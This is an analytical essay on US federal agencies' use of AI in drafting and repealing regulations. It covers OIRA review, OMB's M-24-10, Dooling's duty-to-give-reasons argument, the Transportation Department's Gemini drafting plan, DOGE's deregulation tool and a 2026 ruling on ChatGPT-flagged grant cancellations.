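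Acts of Congress protected AI requirements better. Statutes required agencies to publish AI inventories and compliance plans, and both requirements survived when OMB replaced M-24-10. The right to opt out of an AI decision had no backing in the AI statutes, and OMB dropped it. Chief AI officers are an exception, because they came from Biden's order and Trump's OMB kept them. That still fits Dooling's view, since it suggests that the new administration found them useful.

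Similarly, few agencies published the plans for regulating AI that the 2020 guidance required. The plans were due at OIRA four months after Trump left office. The change of president is probably not the only reason so few were published, but OIRA's backing was not enough to make the requirement effective.

Regulatory review has been much more durable. *OIRA Past & Future* (2019), a working paper from the GW center, observes that OIRA's regulatory functions rest largely on executive orders, which any president can cancel, yet had changed little through six presidential transitions. Trump kept Executive Order 12866 again in 2025. Dooling's claim that OIRA's role follows the president therefore needs some qualification, because presidents have changed what they use the process for much more than the process itself.

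In February 2025 Trump extended that process by ordering independent regulatory agencies to send their significant draft rules to OIRA (Federal Register, 2025). The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its regulation of banks. It also requires OMB's director to set performance standards for the heads of independent agencies and to review their spending. M-24-10 had already applied to most of these agencies' own use of AI, because it used the same statutory definition of "agency" that Trump adopted for regulatory review. Under the order, a significant FCC rule on AI-generated robocalls, for example, would have to go through OIRA.

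The extension gives OIRA more to coordinate. For example, OIRA could notice that the FCC and another agency were about to define the same AI product differently, and make them talk before either published a rule. But the extension does not make OIRA's staff more independent. Trump's stated aim was presidential "supervision and control" of the whole executive branch, and OIRA is one of his means of achieving it.

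The extension also does not make OIRA a supervisor of the government's own AI. Agencies do not submit a benefits model or a chatbot for regulatory review, and OIRA, with its staff of 67, could hardly examine the thousands of AI uses in the public inventories. OIRA has more leverage when an agency uses AI to help justify a regulation. Vought noted in a footnote to the 2020 guidance that the government's information-quality standards, which OIRA oversees, apply to AI used to support a regulatory impact analysis, the study of a rule's costs and benefits. An OIRA desk officer could therefore ask how an agency had checked an AI-generated cost estimate.

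OIRA may not have much time to ask questions. In October 2025 its acting administrator, Jeffrey Clark, promised faster reviews of rules that cut regulation, as Dobkin and colleagues describe. The limit for these reviews fell from 120 days to 28, or to 14 when an agency is repealing a rule it considers unlawful on its face. Susan Dudley, a former OIRA administrator, warned that the change would reduce analytical rigor, coordination between agencies, and accountability.

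## Whether human review is enough when AI drafts a regulation

Dooling was more open to AI drafting in 2023 than she is now. In *Robotic Rulemaking*, a Brookings essay, she and Mark Febrizio suggested that a language model could sort and summarize public comments. Staff would then outline replies for the model to turn into Federal Register prose. The Environmental Protection Agency's air office, for example, could adapt an existing model by training it further on the office's past responses to comments and on material about the Clean Air Act. Dooling and Febrizio thought such tools worked best alongside experts who could check the output.

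Dooling and Febrizio saw both benefits and risks in AI-written comments. Someone who has never written to an agency could ask a chatbot to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission that fireworks frighten small children and pets, and get back an organized letter. But a campaign could use AI to word one objection ten thousand ways. Agencies use text-comparison software to group near-identical comments, so varied wording would leave staff with far more to read. Detecting AI text wouldn't help much, because the APA lets any "person" comment, and a person can submit a letter that a machine drafted. They also worried about comments containing convincing but invented data. If agencies began to suspect every comment, they might discount them all, which the APA does not allow.

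The essay links AI drafting to Dooling's research on contractors. Officials must make the policy decisions in a rule, but contractors may help with much of the surrounding work, according to a Brookings article. Dooling and Potter (2024), in *Regulatory Body Shops*, see little risk in contractors who do clerical work or supply a specific piece of technical expertise. They worry about "body shops", contractors who work inside an agency as if they were its staff. One agency employee said contractors did everything "up to pushing the big red policymaking button". Body shops can have conflicts of interest, weaken the agency's reasoning and, over time, leave it unable to write its own rules.

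A model that drafts most of a rule is more like a contractor that supplies staff to an agency than a laboratory hired to run one test. The model has no other clients to create a conflict of interest, but agency staff who stop drafting may still lose the skill. Dooling and Febrizio left open whether AI would be more or less biased than a contractor, but they noted that a model trained on old text could reinforce the status quo.

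### The argument of *Ghostwriting the Government*

By 2025 Dooling had a general theory, which she summarizes in her 2026 post for Notice & Comment. Applied to regulators, it has four steps:

1. Regulators have a legal duty to give reasons for their rules.
2. Writing is part of working those reasons out.
3. Regulators who have an outsider write the reasons therefore breach the duty.
4. Editing the outsider's draft does not cure the breach.

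Neither the article's abstract nor the post mentions Executive Order 14110 or M-24-10.

**The duty to give reasons.** Dooling expected judges to have the strongest duty to put their reasons in writing, but found that regulators do, because of the APA and the case law around it. Hardly anyone disputes that agencies must explain their rules, but it is less clear whether the law also controls how they arrive at the explanation. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, think it does, at least to a degree. The APA allows a rule only "after consideration of the relevant matter presented", and the D.C. Circuit has insisted that responsibility for policy stay with "the agency rather than the computer". They conclude that an agency that rubber-stamps a model's output has abandoned its duty to deliberate. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official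 Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, calls such arguments reasonable but untested, and a court might uphold a rule with a sound preamble without asking who wrote it.

Judges sometimes find that their first view of a case "won't write", because problems appear once they try to put it on paper. Dooling thinks regulators need the same check: "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." That tends to be true, but people can also find flaws in other ways. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026), an essay for the *Harvard Journal on Legislation*, suggests having a model argue against a proposal or set out competing views. An official who spends an afternoon answering those objections may think harder than one who adapts last year's preamble. Still, the tendency may be enough to justify a legal duty, since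 no court can measure how hard an official thought.

Agencies have long outsourced some of the work of handling public comments. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, Cary Coglianese, a regulation scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces, which software now does quickly. Coglianese was talking about sorting, not drafting, and was not answering Dooling. But sorting is hard to separate completely from drafting, because whoever decides that four hundred letters make the same point has already made a judgment about what the agency must answer.

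Dooling does not expect Cabinet secretaries to draft rules themselves. She says a rule is the product of the whole agency, so the staff who write it belong to the body that must give reasons for it. She counts lobbyists, contractors and AI systems as outsiders. This distinction between staff and outsiders is the weakest point in her argument. A secretary who signs a staff draft hasn't written it either, so the exception for staff makes sense only if thinking by anyone in the agency counts. But then a staff lawyer who outlines a preamble, has a model draft it and rewrites half of it can also claim to have done the agency's thinking.

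Dooling says the temptation to accept a draft's framing when editing can be too great, particularly for busy people. Ascher takes this risk seriously, and his Harvard essay quotes her line about skipping the writing. But he compares a model to a junior employee whose work needs close review. He proposes that reviewers see the prompts behind a draft, and that staff put important questions to the model more than once and never generate more text than they have time to check. He also says they should not use a model where checking its answer would take as long as doing the work. For example, a lawyer can check a model's claim that a rule fits one court decision, but would struggle to check that it fits every relevant precedent.

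Ascher leaves open whether such review would satisfy administrative law. He and Lewis say that substantial human work "would change the analysis", but do not say how much is enough. Dooling is less willing to accept human review as enough, at least for preambles and analysis. Skerry (2026), in a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, goes further and opposes all use of AI in rulemaking.

Careful review would also use up much of the time that AI saves. Ascher thinks an agency might need about as much human oversight and judgment as it does in an ordinary rulemaking.

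### "Use cases" and "humans in the loop"

The term "use case" comes from software design, where developers ask users what they want before building it. Calling something a use case means only that somebody has proposed it. Dooling asks who the users of a rulemaking system are. They might be political appointees, career staff or the public that lives under the rules, and she doubts that the public asked for machine-written safety regulations.

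Dooling lists proposed uses of AI from the modest to the alarming: searching for outdated regulations and fraud, sorting comments, suggesting changes to a human draft, writing the first draft, and writing an entire rule that an official barely reads. She does not say where the good uses stop, but her theory rules out AI first drafts of preambles and analysis. She would probably accept suggestions on a human draft, since the official has already done the writing.

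Dooling dislikes the phrase "human in the loop" because it makes a small role sound like a safeguard. In her view, a person who approves what a system proposes is no longer "in the driver's seat". She would prefer that people run the process and use algorithms within it.

### The Transportation Department's plan

In December 2025 the Department of Transportation (DOT) showed more than 100 employees how Google's Gemini could draft rules. According to ProPublica, the presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work and called most of what goes into preambles "word salad". He typed in a topic, and Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule but seemed to lack the regulatory text. He suggested that staff would catch any invented facts. One employee took this to mean that their job would be "to proofread this machine product".

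Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, later said that getting a draft out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes and that a rule could go from idea to OIRA-ready draft in 30 days. He wanted rules that were "good enough," not perfect or even very good. The 20 minutes cover only generating the draft, and ProPublica does not report a minimum time for reviewing it.

DOT's plan conflicts with nearly every step of Dooling's argument. Letting a machine write a preamble does no harm if the preamble is word salad, but if it contains the agency's reasons, it is the part officials most need to write themselves. The plan would probably also fail Ascher's more lenient test, because the department has fewer people to check the drafts. It has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 attorneys.

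### DOGE's plan and its review times

DOGE wanted to repeal about 100,000 of more than 200,000 federal regulations, according to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*, which summarizes a Washington Post report on leaked slides. Dooling calls the slides "astonishing" and reads them as a plan to do this with 7 percent of the usual human involvement, with lawyers spending 30 minutes on each proposed and final rule.

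Documents that DOGE gave the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), released as *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), contain a version of the same estimate, expressed in average hours per section of a regulation.

| Lawyers' task | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the proposal | 10 | 0.5 |
| Analyze and answer 100,000 or more comments | 10 | 0.2 |
| Draft the final rule | 10 | 0.5 |
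| Total | 30 | 1.2 |

DOGE labeled the saving 93 percent, but a drop from 30 hours to 1.2 is 96 percent. The 93 percent may also include policy staff's time. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reports a drop from 36 hours to 2.4 for legal and policy teams together, which is 93 percent, though it describes those hours as time spent on comments.

A section is one numbered provision, and a single rule can repeal dozens of them. If the Post's slides counted time per section, Dooling's figure of 30 minutes per rule is too low. A proposal to repeal 20 sections would get ten hours of a lawyer's time, which is still very little for a document that has to survive a lawsuit.

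The figures for comments are much worse. Twelve minutes for 100,000 comments is about seven thousandths of a second each. (Ascher and Lewis describe the 12 minutes as the time for reviewing a whole proposal, but in the HUD version it covers only the comments.) Even the supposed ten hours without AI would allow only about a third of a second per comment. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the baseline was "wildly incorrect" because reviewing comments often took weeks, even for rules the department wanted to issue quickly.

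DOGE promised that agency staff would make every decision, but its instructions made deletion "the default case". Staff had to write three or four sentences of explanation to keep a provision the tool had marked for deletion, but only one to delete a provision it had marked to keep. The software would then use these notes to draft the proposed rule. Because the APA requires an agency to justify what it changes, deleting a provision legally requires more explanation than keeping it, yet DOGE asked for less.

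Some of the tool's criteria also required value judgments, such as whether a rule's costs to private parties "appear to outweigh public benefits". A human reviewer who had a few minutes for each section, and had to write more to disagree with the tool, would probably agree with it most of the time.

It is unclear whether HUD ever used the tool to repeal anything. DOGE has reportedly disbanded, according to The Regulatory Review's *DOGE Is Dead, But Deregulation Is Just Getting Started* (2025).

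### A court ruling on DOGE's use of ChatGPT

In May 2026 a federal court ruled against the government in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a case about canceled grants. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, describes how two DOGE employees gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum that wanted to create an "inclusive" experience, and a documentary about the Colfax Massacre because the event had affected Black civil rights. DOGE canceled more than 1,400 grants.

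The court rejected the government's argument that ChatGPT had merely supplied context. It found that the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes" because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the test. It also found violations of the First Amendment and equal protection.

The ruling did not decide whether officials must write their own reasons. An agency could even try to use it against Dooling, by arguing that if a model's discriminatory words count as the government's own, so does a model's explanation of a rule. But an agency can be responsible for words it has not thought through, just as a politician is answerable for a ghostwritten speech even if he did not read it beforehand.

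### Whether M-24-10 would have covered an AI-drafted rule

OMB replaced M-24-10 before either plan became public. Neither OMB nor Dooling appears to have said whether the memo covered AI-drafted regulations, so any answer has to be inferred from the memo's definitions.

The rights-impacting category probably would not have applied, because it covered only decisions about a specific individual or entity. A model that scored one borrower's application could have met that definition, but a model could have helped repeal a fair-lending rule that protects millions of borrowers without meeting it.

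The safety-impacting category had no such limit. If the inspection interval in a gas pipeline rule came from Gemini and officials accepted it, the output would arguably have been a principal basis for a decision affecting human life. If engineers had already chosen the interval and Gemini only drafted the explanation, the output probably would not have counted, although Dooling would still object. DOGE's tool fits the definition better when it recommends deleting a safety rule, because it proposes the decision. The memo's list of uses presumed to be safety-impacting did not include drafting regulations, so the agency would have had to decide for itself whether the definition applied.

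Coverage would have brought some useful checks, including testing that might have exposed invented citations and training on automation bias, which addresses part of Dooling's worry about editing. But the human oversight practice only required agencies to identify decisions that AI could not make without additional human oversight. An agency could have said it complied if its lawyers edited and signed every draft, which is the arrangement Dooling considers inadequate.

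Agencies' public AI inventories can also reveal drafting tools, whether or not the minimum practices apply to those tools. Ascher notes in his Harvard essay that the Treasury Department has reported a tool that finds regulations to rescind and drafts the documents. FedScoop reports that HUD's inventory does not list DOGE's tool.

### What better models would change

Dooling says in the 2026 post that AI systems "are not capable of making values-laden policy decisions". This claim is separate from the one about duty, and better models could weaken it. Raso (2025), in *AI-Generated Regulation*, found that models were not ready to draft rules because they gave too much weight to the number of comments on each side and their reasoning was too cursory. He expected them to improve, and today's models are far stronger than the ones he tested. Many of Ascher and Lewis's points about invented facts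 and long documents could also weaken with time.

Part of Dooling's claim, though, is about authority rather than ability. A model might weigh the cost of a truck-safety rule against the lives it would save as well as any official does, but it would still have no authority to choose between them. Dooling similarly believes that what matters most about OIRA is whom voters elect to oversee such judgments.

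The argument about duty applies even when the AI's draft is good, just as a student who buys an excellent term paper has still not done the assignment. Better models may make the problem worse, because an editor who finds no mistakes in fifty drafts is likely to read the next one less carefully. Evidence about people would be a better test of Dooling's theory. Researchers could give agency lawyers the same rulemaking record with a serious flaw hidden in it, have half write the preamble and half edit a model's version, and count how many in each group find the flaw.
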